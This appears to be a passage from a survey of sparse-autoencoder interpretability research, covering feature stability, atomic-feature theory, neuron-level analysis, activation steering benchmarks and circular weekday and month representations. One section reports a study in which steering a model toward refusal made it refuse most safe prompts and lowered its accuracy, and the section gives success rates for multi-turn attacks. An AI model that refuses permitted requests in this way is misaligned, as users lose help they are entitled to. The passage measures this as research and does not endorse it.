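Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature's decoder direction recurred. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 30% because the SAEs are smaller than Paulo and Belrose's and the encoder doesn't have to match. Training on up to 10 billion tokens lowered the unstable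 share only to about 8%, where it levelled off.

Removing the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. They did this to make the comparison fair, because unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones.

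The unstable features had different directions in each run, but together they filled much the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial directions in a 32-dimensional space, confining 20 of the directions to a single plane. Different runs agreed almost perfectly on the other 80, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. An SAE can therefore find the right plane and still learn different directions within it on each run. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way. Bhalla and colleagues independently argue that concepts with several dimensions should lead to such disagreements, which would include circular concepts, since a circle needs two dimensions.

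### The case for atomic features

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argued in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that splitting and instability are consistent with a true list of features, and should be expected if SAEs recover only part of it.

They begin with a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, which assumes a list of M directions, of which at most K are active on any input, all with non-negative strengths. The directions must also be distinct enough that the strengths can be recovered from the activation vector. They prove that, if inputs combine the directions in enough different ways, any other list that reproduces every vector exactly must use at least as many active directions, and a shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many.

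This theorem does not cover the blue square. A single "blue square" direction works only if blue and square always occur in the same proportion. It would be wrong for a shape with twice as much blue as square in its vector. The theorem assumes that strengths vary enough to rule out such combined directions.

Since M is probably enormous, a real SAE has room for only some of the list. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle concerns a dictionary with m features, trained with the right sparsity budget and to nearly the lowest possible error. Such a dictionary recovers every atomic feature whose frequency p satisfies

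p ≥ C × T(m)

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all the atomic features outside the m most common, and C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the SAE recovers more of the list, starting from the most common features.

As an analogy, someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need another word for "no sidewalk", which would cancel the saving. Varied inputs therefore favor separate words.

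If frequency falls with the square of rank, the guarantee is only that a dictionary of 10,000 features will recover on the order of 100 atomic ones, though SAEs recovered a much larger share in simulations. The principle also allows two SAEs to learn the same common features but differ on the rest, which fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features fire less often.

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on 90 million texts.

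| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Many features of a small SAE recur in every larger one | Match the directions of a 4,096-feature SAE to those of all five larger sizes | 73% recur in all five for one model, 69% for the other |
| SAEs trained on different data share the features common in both | Match 16,384-feature SAEs trained on different collections of text | 26 to 59% match; for principal components, at most 15% |
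| Large enough SAEs recover both general and specific features | Find the best feature for each level of three hierarchies: word prefixes, places and species | Average recovery at every level is highest at 65,536 or 131,072 features |

The third prediction is the most surprising because it implies that a general feature lost to splitting should come back. This happened for the prefix "a". At 512 features, one feature caught 88% to 100% of the examples starting with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 features, the best "a" feature still caught all the "ah" examples but only 24% of "ab", 34% of "ap" and 39% of "as", and narrower features had taken over. At 131,072 features, a general "a" feature again caught at least 93% of each group, and the narrow features existed alongside it.

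Peng and colleagues explain the dip with an example about pets. An SAE with one feature learns "pet". With two features, it does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature fires for all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

The number of active features matters as well as the size of the dictionary. In the main experiments, the limit on active features rose with dictionary size, from 32 to 128, and the dip disappeared when the researchers gave smaller SAEs the higher limit. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from limits that are too low. This could also explain why Chanin and colleagues saw more absorption in wider SAEs, but nobody has shown that a higher limit would eliminate that absorption.

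The main limit of Peng and colleagues' result is that both models are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. The evidence for absorption and for disagreement between runs comes from activations inside models that predict text token by token. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test. Their result makes it unsafe to treat splitting as proof that atomic features don't exist, but it doesn't yet show that the features of a typical language-model SAE are atomic.

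### Neurons as the units

The model's own units may be its neurons. SAEs became popular largely because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread much of the evidence for this mixing. The paper treats each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate "pole", so a neuron that can go positive or negative has two. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single role.

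Many of the odd mixtures of inputs that a neuron responds to make sense when one follows the neuron through training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata also found that small image models have a neuron for cars in general, while larger ones have neurons for many kinds of car, which looks a lot like feature splitting even though no SAE is involved.

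In November, a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test was easier than it sounds, because the comparison was with random text rather than with passages similar to the ones on which the neuron fires. Activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching a neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

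Other groups have reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote one of the Gospels. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

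The strongest reply so far is about scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold, so there is more to explain on each token. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire results depend on, and wants tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

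Neurons have one clear advantage over SAE features, which is that a trained model has only one set of them, while a second SAE run can produce a different list of features. But neurons cover only the feed-forward blocks, and attention also writes to the residual stream. Tigges and colleagues' model also kept 320 neurons active in the selected blocks of each layer, several times the 50 or 100 features that Qwen-Scope allows for one vector. That comparison is rough because the two kinds of unit describe different parts of the model.

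### Kinds and intervals

The word "splitting" can obscure an important difference between dividing a category into kinds and dividing a continuous quantity into ranges. A feature for dogs might be replaced by features for poodles, beagles and other breeds, while a feature for temperature might be replaced by features for 10 to 15 degrees, 15 to 20 degrees, and so on. The number of features needed to detect the original concept could be the same in both cases.

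Dog breeds are separate kinds that can be listed in any order, and a general "dog" feature is enough to record what they share. Temperatures have an order, and the boundaries between their features could just as well be at 12 and 17 degrees. If one boundary is at 20 degrees, then 19 and 21 fall under different features, while 16 and 19 share one. A general feature that fires whenever a text mentions temperature doesn't fix this, because it carries no information about which temperatures are close together. The claim that SAEs shatter curved concepts is only about cutting up a continuum.

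Most of the evidence on splitting and absorption has little to do with shattering, because the examples (base64 characters, first letters and Einstein) involve kinds of things rather than continuous quantities. Neurons can also divide up a continuum. Some neurons in image models each detect curves at a narrow range of angles.

Peng and colleagues think that atomic features are compatible with curved concepts. Features whose activations rise and fall together can trace out a curve even if their directions are unrelated, and small groups of features recovered such shapes for dates and color codes. However, their exact assumptions rule out one simple case, an unbroken circle centred on the origin. Opposite points on this circle have vectors that sum to zero, so adding their two codes would give at most 2K active features, all with positive strengths, that reconstruct the zero vector, which the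 assumptions forbid. A circle shifted away from the origin can still fit, for instance because all its points share a "this is a date" component.

Weekdays are an awkward case because they are seven distinct kinds that also form a cycle. Seven features may be the right answer, but if the model passes Olah's midnight test, those features have split a continuum into pieces.

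## Steering a model with its features

Steering means altering a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. A feature can be useful for this even if it isn't one of the model's own units. If raising a feature's activation reliably makes the model write about bridges, the feature can be used to control that subject, even if a larger dictionary might split it into several features. Steering also tests a feature's label, because the texts that activate a feature don't show how it affects what the model writes next.

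### Adding and clamping

The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activation vector, usually at one layer and at every token:

h′ = h + αd

The number α is the steering strength. The alternative, clamping, holds the feature's activation at a chosen value. The SAE encodes h, the researcher replaces the feature's activation f with α, and the decoder turns the edited code back into a vector. The reconstruction ĥ always misses something, so Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, add the error h − ĥ back afterwards, as Templeton and colleagues did. The other features' terms then cancel, leaving

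h′ = h + (α − f)d

Clamping therefore amounts to adding a quantity that depends on how active the feature already was.

The five-feature dictionary from earlier, with JumpReLU thresholds of 0.8, shows the difference. Its fourth feature has the direction d₄ = (−0.6, −0.8, 0). The feature is off for h = (2, 0.2, 1) and has an activation of 1.5 for g = (−0.9, −1.2, 0).

| Operation on the fourth feature | Result for h | Result for g |
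|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0.2, 1) | (−0.9, −1.2, 0) |
| Add 5 | (−1, −3.8, 1) | (−3.9, −5.2, 0) |
| Clamp to 5 | (−1, −3.8, 1) | (−3, −4, 0) |
| Clamp to 0 | (2, 0.2, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

For h, adding 5 and clamping to 5 both bring the feature to 5. For g, adding 5 brings it to 6.5, while clamping brings it to 5. Clamping to zero removes the feature wherever it occurs, which adding the same amount everywhere cannot do.

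The example also shows how steering can have side effects. Encoding the steered h again with the SAE gives (0, 0, 1, 3.64, 1.48) instead of the original (2, 0, 1, 0, 0). Interference has switched the first feature off and the fifth on, although nobody changed either directly. The later layers receive only the vector, so a large push along one direction can change what they read along others. Directions in a real dictionary usually overlap much less, but there are thousands of them.

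SAE features have two main rivals. One is the difference in means, for which a researcher collects texts that express a concept and texts that don't, and subtracts the average activation vectors:

w = mean(with the concept) − mean(without it)

The researcher then adds a multiple of w, as with d. This vector also includes any other differences between the two sets of texts, so the sets need to otherwise match well. The other alternative is prompting, which means asking the model in words. It requires no access to the activations.

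SAEs became popular for steering largely because they save work. Someone who wants a model to write about bridges can search a published SAE's automatic labels for "bridge" and try the matching features, without collecting example texts. Browsing the labels may also reveal concepts the user would not have thought to look for.

### Golden Gate Claude

In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic shut the demonstration down after 24 hours, according to dlouapre. He tried to reproduce it in Llama 3.1 8B with the Eiffel Tower and found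 this harder than it looks.

Golden Gate Claude showed that one feature can affect replies on almost any subject. It is weaker evidence that steering is a practical tool, because the feature brought up the bridge where most people wouldn't want it, such as in reply to a question about how to spend $10. In October 2024 Anthropic followed it with a more systematic test on social biases, *Evaluating feature steering*. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, cite that test as showing that steering could produce the intended behavior but also hurt general performance, and that a good description of when a feature fires could fail to predict what steering with it would do.

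Goodfire had tried to turn the method into a product a month earlier, with a chat interface for steering Llama 3 8B. The interface estimated which features had contributed most to any given word in a reply, and users could turn those features up or down. The developers noticed that some features steered reliably while others that looked very similar did almost nothing. They suspected that the model builds up some concepts over several layers, so an SAE at one layer controls only part of them. They also found groups of features that fired on similar inputs. Raising one feature in a group was usually enough to produce a behavior, but preventing the behavior often required suppressing several. In February 2026 Goodfire announced that it had deprecated the demo and its API.

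### The AxBench comparison

Demonstrations of steering use hand-picked features. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in the chat-tuned Gemma 2 2B and two in the 9B version. The concepts came from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope features, so each concept had an SAE feature that supposedly represented it.

For each concept, the steered model responded to ten general instructions at 14 different strengths. A judge model then gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

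3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a single zero makes the overall score zero. A model that writes fluently about a bridge but ignores the question therefore scores zero. Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each concept using five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five.

They also had a language model write 144 training examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept, for the methods that need them, including LoRA and ReFT-r1. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction by training it both to detect the concept and to produce it. The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher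 reading than a text without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Prompting was far ahead, and its lead was larger on the 9B model, where it scored about 1.07 and SAE features scored between 0.14 and 0.19. The difference in means did only somewhat better than SAEs, with a win rate of 59% across concepts, counting ties as half a win. But the concepts came from the SAEs' own labels, which should have given the SAEs an advantage.

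The last two rows show that a feature can be very good at detecting a concept and still be poor at steering the model toward it. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to find the feature that best detected each concept, detection improved greatly but steering got slightly worse.

Some of the gap may come from the set-up. Wu and colleagues think it is partly due to the automatic labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. For the 2B model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the version without chat tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an obvious advantage in a model trained to follow prompts.

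### Features that read and features that write

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, suggested why a feature that detects a concept well may not steer the model well. Some features mostly respond to the input, while others mostly affect the output. To tell them apart, they used the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to list the tokens that the direction would promote. A feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that appear among the first 20 on this list.

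For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and check whether the listed tokens become more likely. If the best-ranked of these tokens has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, the score is the increase in

(1 − r/V) × p

This takes a single run of the model for each feature and no example texts, so it keeps the main attraction of SAEs.

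In both Gemma 2 models, input scores were high in the early layers and output scores were high in the late ones. Few features scored highly on both. One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. When Arad and colleagues turned it up far enough to have an effect, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, which matched the feature's top tokens.

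Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B using only features with an output score of at least 0.1. They report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores Wu and colleagues had published, but their own rerun without any selection already scored much higher than those published scores.

| SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
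| Rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Selection alone therefore raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, most of the reported improvement came from rerunning the test, perhaps because of different instructions or an inconsistent judge. This is a reason to distrust small differences between AxBench scores from different papers. Each concept has one feature, so selection also removes concepts from the test. The final row covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the published LoRA and prompting scores cover all the concepts.

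### Better labels

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They replaced the automatic labels with topics from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts with words such as "baseball". They measured how well each feature's firing predicted each tag. They dropped any tag with too few posts and any feature with a very low output score, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They then clamped these features in Gemma 2 9B, choosing the best of 20 strengths for each pair.

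With tags from several of the forums, steering scored roughly 0.6, about the same as LoRA in AxBench. The choice of steering strength is unlikely to explain the improvement, because Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that AxBench used one strength for all features. Leaving out the output score lowered the results only modestly, so most of the gain seems to come from matching features to the right topics.

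The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run LoRA on their own topics. Prompting did better on the new topics than on the old ones, probably because the new ones are simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Prompting still scored higher than steering overall, but steering nearly matched it on the concept score alone, which had not happened with the automatic labels. That supports the claim that the new labels describe what the features do. The same procedure failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the Llama Scope SAEs.

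An answer can score well without being useful. In one example, the instruction was to suggest names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school. With a dinosaur feature clamped, the model suggested names for a dinosaur channel instead. The judge gave this answer full marks for following the instruction and 1.5 overall.

### Does a more interpretable SAE steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with features that are easier to interpret are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three small language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how well descriptions of the features predicted when they fire, and steering by the AxBench method.

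They compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if both rankings order every pair of SAEs the same way and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. The coefficient was 0.298, which means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, those with about 50 active features, where the coefficient was 0.54. There was no clear link among SAEs with 160 or more.

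Wang and colleagues also tried choosing features in a new way, by amplifying each one and measuring how much the log-probability of the model's most likely next token changes, in either direction. In Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, while choosing features by output score raised it to 0.233. The paper's headline figure of a 52.52% improvement over the output score is the difference between two percentage gains over the baseline. Comparing the steering scores directly gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13% in the three models. Even these may be slightly too high, because the researchers tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

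Among the features chosen this way, the coefficient fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An SAE's interpretability score is therefore little help to someone who already chooses features by their effect. This doesn't contradict Jørgensen and Hansen, because a label can be right about a particular feature even if SAEs with better average labels are no better for steering.

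Selecting features by statistical association can also miss useful ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that using only the highest-scoring features is suboptimal, and that adding related features produced by splitting can help.

### What steering costs

AxBench measures whether a response is fluent and follows the instruction, but not whether it is correct. O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI and Microsoft, checked correctness while trying to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They looked at which features fired while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, clamped them, and chose the one that raised refusals most consistently. They also tested a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before responding.

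| | No intervention | Feature clamped to 10 | Feature clamped to 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

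Steering made the model refuse far more unsafe prompts, and it did so more effectively than the system prompt. But at the higher setting the model also refused most of the safe prompts, and its score on MMLU, a test with four options per question, was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The system prompt stopped slightly more multi-turn attacks, with almost no loss of knowledge or mathematical ability.

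O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on these benchmarks, so refusals did not cause the lower scores, although the steered model had developed a strong preference for answer C. The damage was also not specific to safety, since clamping a feature for philosophy could lower the scores even more. With that feature clamped, the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In a smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B, steering also increased refusals and lowered scores, with mathematics falling from 79% to 61%.

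The researchers don't know what causes the damage. Overlap between directions, as in the worked example, is one possibility. The SAE was small and was placed at the sixth layer. Arad and colleagues found few good output features in early layers, at least in Gemma, so a later layer or a larger dictionary might do less damage. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest steering only when a classifier flags a prompt as suspicious, which would leave ordinary requests unsteered.

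A poor measure can make steering look more harmful than it is. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, used features for particular languages to make three models translate English sentences without naming the target language in the prompt. The output was in the right language 92% of the time on average, but its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was much lower than with prompting (22.6 against 44.0 for French in Llama 3.1 8B). When the researchers read the outputs, they found that most translations were correct but that the steered models kept writing afterwards, often nonsense.

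They then gave Llama 3.1 8B a passage and a question in English and required an answer in another language.

| Language | Right language: prompting | Right language: steering | Right language: both | Correct answers: prompting | Correct answers: steering | Correct answers: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 36% | 38% | 84% | 27% | 27% | 60% |
| Spanish | 29% | 80% | 95% | 18% | 44% | 64% |
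| Chinese | 20% | 82% | 96% | 13% | 46% | 55% |

Steering beat prompting in two of the three languages, and combining the two worked best in all three. Among answers in the right language, accuracy was broadly similar for all the methods, so steering did little harm to accuracy here. The test had only 100 questions per language, and the researchers reported the best of three features. They also used the base version of Llama, without chat training, which probably made prompting less effective than it would be in a chatbot.

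Some of the damage comes from pushing equally hard at every token. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, found that constant steering on mathematics problems could leave a model repeating a single word. Xie's remedy is to start with a strong push and reduce it with each new token:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

where t counts the tokens written so far, and ω and k set how quickly the push fades. With this change, a feature associated with reasoning led Gemma 2 models to work through problems step by step, and did better than a difference in means.

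On formatting tasks with constant steering, however, the difference in means did better than SAE features. It made Gemma 2 9B produce valid JSON, a structured data format, 98% of the time, compared with 44% for one JSON feature and 0% for another. For writing in lowercase, the difference in means reached 96%, two SAE features reached 91% and 92%, and a direct instruction reached 80%. Neither feature's label had any obvious connection with lowercase, so someone browsing the labels would not have found these features.

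### When to use it

On most of this evidence, prompting is the better way to get a chatbot to do something it can be asked to do. Someone who already has a hundred or so good examples can also fine-tune the model or train a steering direction directly, which did much better than SAE features in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen's supervised labels narrow that gap, but they require a large collection of tagged texts, which removes much of the convenience that made SAEs attractive.

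SAE steering makes more sense when there are no examples to train on, or when a model keeps drifting from its prompt, as Llama did in the question-answering test. In such cases it is worth trying several features, choosing among them by their effect on the output, and running ordinary capability tests at the intended steering strength.

Steering may be most useful in research. Jørgensen and Hansen call it "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for production, but they value it as a check on labels. If a feature labeled "baseball" fires on baseball posts and also makes the model write about baseball, that is evidence for the label that reading more posts could not provide. The test works best for concepts that a model can express more or less strongly. Steering with a Monday feature might support its label without showing whether the model also represents Monday as the day before Tuesday.

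## Evidence that some concepts lie on curves

A model could represent the order of the days of the week by placing them around a circle. But each point on a circle has two coordinates, so a plot of the circle doesn't show whether its plane holds one two-dimensional concept or two one-dimensional ones. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to tell the difference.

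### One concept or two

They call a multi-dimensional representation reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that are either separable or a mixture. Separable means that a and b are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b)

A representation is separable if its coordinates split into two statistically independent parts, a and b. One example is the latitude and longitude of places. A representation is a mixture if its vectors fall into two groups that don't overlap and b is zero throughout one group, so that group has fewer dimensions. Dog breeds are a mixture if each breed has its own perpendicular direction, because a poodle vector is then zero along all the other breeds' directions. A representation is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

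An unbroken circle is irreducible. Knowing a point's first coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the second, so the coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent because a circle looks the same from every angle. It isn't a mixture either, since no straight line contains more than two of its points.

Real activations never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned them into two scores. The separability index is the least information that one part gives about the other across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of the vectors that fits into a narrow band around a line. An irreducible representation should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Seven tight clusters, one for each day of the week, have a higher mixture index than a full circle because a line can always pass through two clusters,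 which contain 2/7 of the vectors if all the days are equally common.

### Circles for weekdays and months

To search for such representations, the researchers grouped SAE features with similar directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and scored each cloud of points. Among 1,000 groups for GPT-2, the one for weekdays ranked 9th, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th and the one for months 28th. The researchers had already spotted all three by eye, so the ranks are mostly evidence that the scoring works. In Mistral 7B, weekdays and months also formed circles in calendar order. The researchers found few other multi-dimensional representations that anyone could interpret, and they don't know whether such representations are rare or their method misses them.

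A model can represent a concept on a circle without using that circle to compute its answers. Engels and colleagues asked three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is", pairing each day of the week with every offset from one to seven days, and did the same with the months of the year.

| Model | Weekday questions right, out of 49 | Month questions right, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
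| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task.

For the other two models, the researchers tested the circle by patching, which means overwriting part of an activation vector during a run and seeing how the output changes. They fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the vectors at the weekday token to the points

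(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

where d is the number of the day. In a prompt about Monday, they then replaced the circle coordinates with those of another day, such as Friday, and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the prompts. At that token, the later layers received nothing about the day except a point on a circle. In early layers this shifted the models' answers almost as much as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt about Friday, especially for weekdays. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

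Patching with the plane found through the SAE also changed the model's answers. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it was slightly less effective than the fitted map, but it was much more effective when applied to other layers. At layer 6, patching with the layer-8 SAE plane still changed the answers strongly, while the map fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

Olah asked whether anything lies between the days. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday", and plotted the layer-30 vectors in the plane of the weekdays. The vectors for the early phrases lay closer to Monday, and those for the late phrases lay closer to Wednesday. Mistral passes a version of the midnight test, at least for these phrases.

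### The sum is somewhere else

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found weekday and month circles in Llama 3.1 8B at the token that names the day or month. It did not find that the model adds by rotating around these circles, for example by turning three-sevenths of the way around to add three days to Wednesday. The model combines the month with the offset at layer 18, at the last token, but the researchers couldn't reliably find the circle at that token until layers 22 to 25.

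At layer 18 the model does ordinary addition. For "six months after August" it computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving the relevant part of the vector between prompts. When they moved it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved it in the other direction, the model tended to answer 14 (or, oddly, 114), and never a month. Even when the model had answered the months question wrongly, this transfer recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases (for example, 30 for "twenty months after October"), which suggests that the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the result.

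This doesn't contradict the patching result, because a model can read the day from a circle and then do the arithmetic on numbers. But it weakens Engels and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the circles are the units of computation for these tasks. The two studies used different Llama versions, and Feucht and colleagues didn't test Mistral or questions that count backwards.

The addition still uses circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. On the circle with period 10, for example, 4 and 14 share a position. At layer 18, 28 neurons account for most of that layer's contribution to these sums, and switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. The researchers located the circles using only addition problems, and could then steer answers about months, weekdays and hours by changing the angles. They had to enlarge the circles tenfold, so other parts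 of the vector probably carry some of the same information.

### Curved concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues looked at a wider range of concepts in the same model. They wrote a template for each concept, filled it in with different values, recorded the layer-19 vector at the last token, and plotted the principal components. The table shows five of the nine concepts they list.

| Concept | Template | Prompts | Shape |
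|---|---|---|---|
| Color | "The hex code … is for the color" | about 900 | paraboloid (a bowl) |
| Temperature | "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" | 150 | line |
| Age | "They are … years old." | 99 | line |
| Weekday | "It's … on …", with a time and a day | 420 | circle |
| Year | "The date is …" | 199 | helix |

In the color bowl, hue runs around the rim and lightness is a second coordinate. The word "line" for temperature and age is ambiguous, because Bhalla and colleagues describe the plots in general as curved and may only mean a path with two ends. If the paths are straight, the ordinary linear representation hypothesis covers them, so temperature and age are weaker examples than weekdays or colors.

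To see whether position on a shape affects the output, the researchers divided each concept's range into 5 to 10 bins and averaged the vectors in each bin. They then moved one prompt's vector from each average to the next in small steps along straight lines. For temperature, they added ", which is" to the prompt and tracked the probabilities of seven words from "freezing" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and in a sensible order, and the other concepts gave similar results.

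The sweep shows that the model responds to these positions, but it is weaker evidence for the curve. A network's output usually changes smoothly when its input does, and the researchers chose the order of the averages. Manifold steering compares a path along the curve with a straight shortcut, so it tests more directly whether the curvature matters.

### Why text would produce circles

The shapes may come from the models' training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, counted how often pairs of words occur near each other in Wikipedia. How often the names of two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart the months are in the year, after adjusting for how common each name is. This is a symmetry because the adjusted frequency stays nearly the same when both months shift by the same amount.

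Simple word-embedding models such as word2vec learn a vector for each word from these counts. In effect, they find the main patterns in a large table of how strongly each pair of words is associated. In the part of the table for months, each row is the previous row shifted along by one place, and the main patterns in any such table are waves. The first two waves go through one cycle a year, the next two go through two cycles, and so on. If x runs from −1 to 1 over the year, a month's vector is proportional to

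(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …)

The association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between them. In that case, the amplitude aₙ of the nth wave is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), where a larger σ means that the association falls off more slowly. The slowest waves are therefore the largest, so they provide the top two principal components, and a plot of those components shows a circle.

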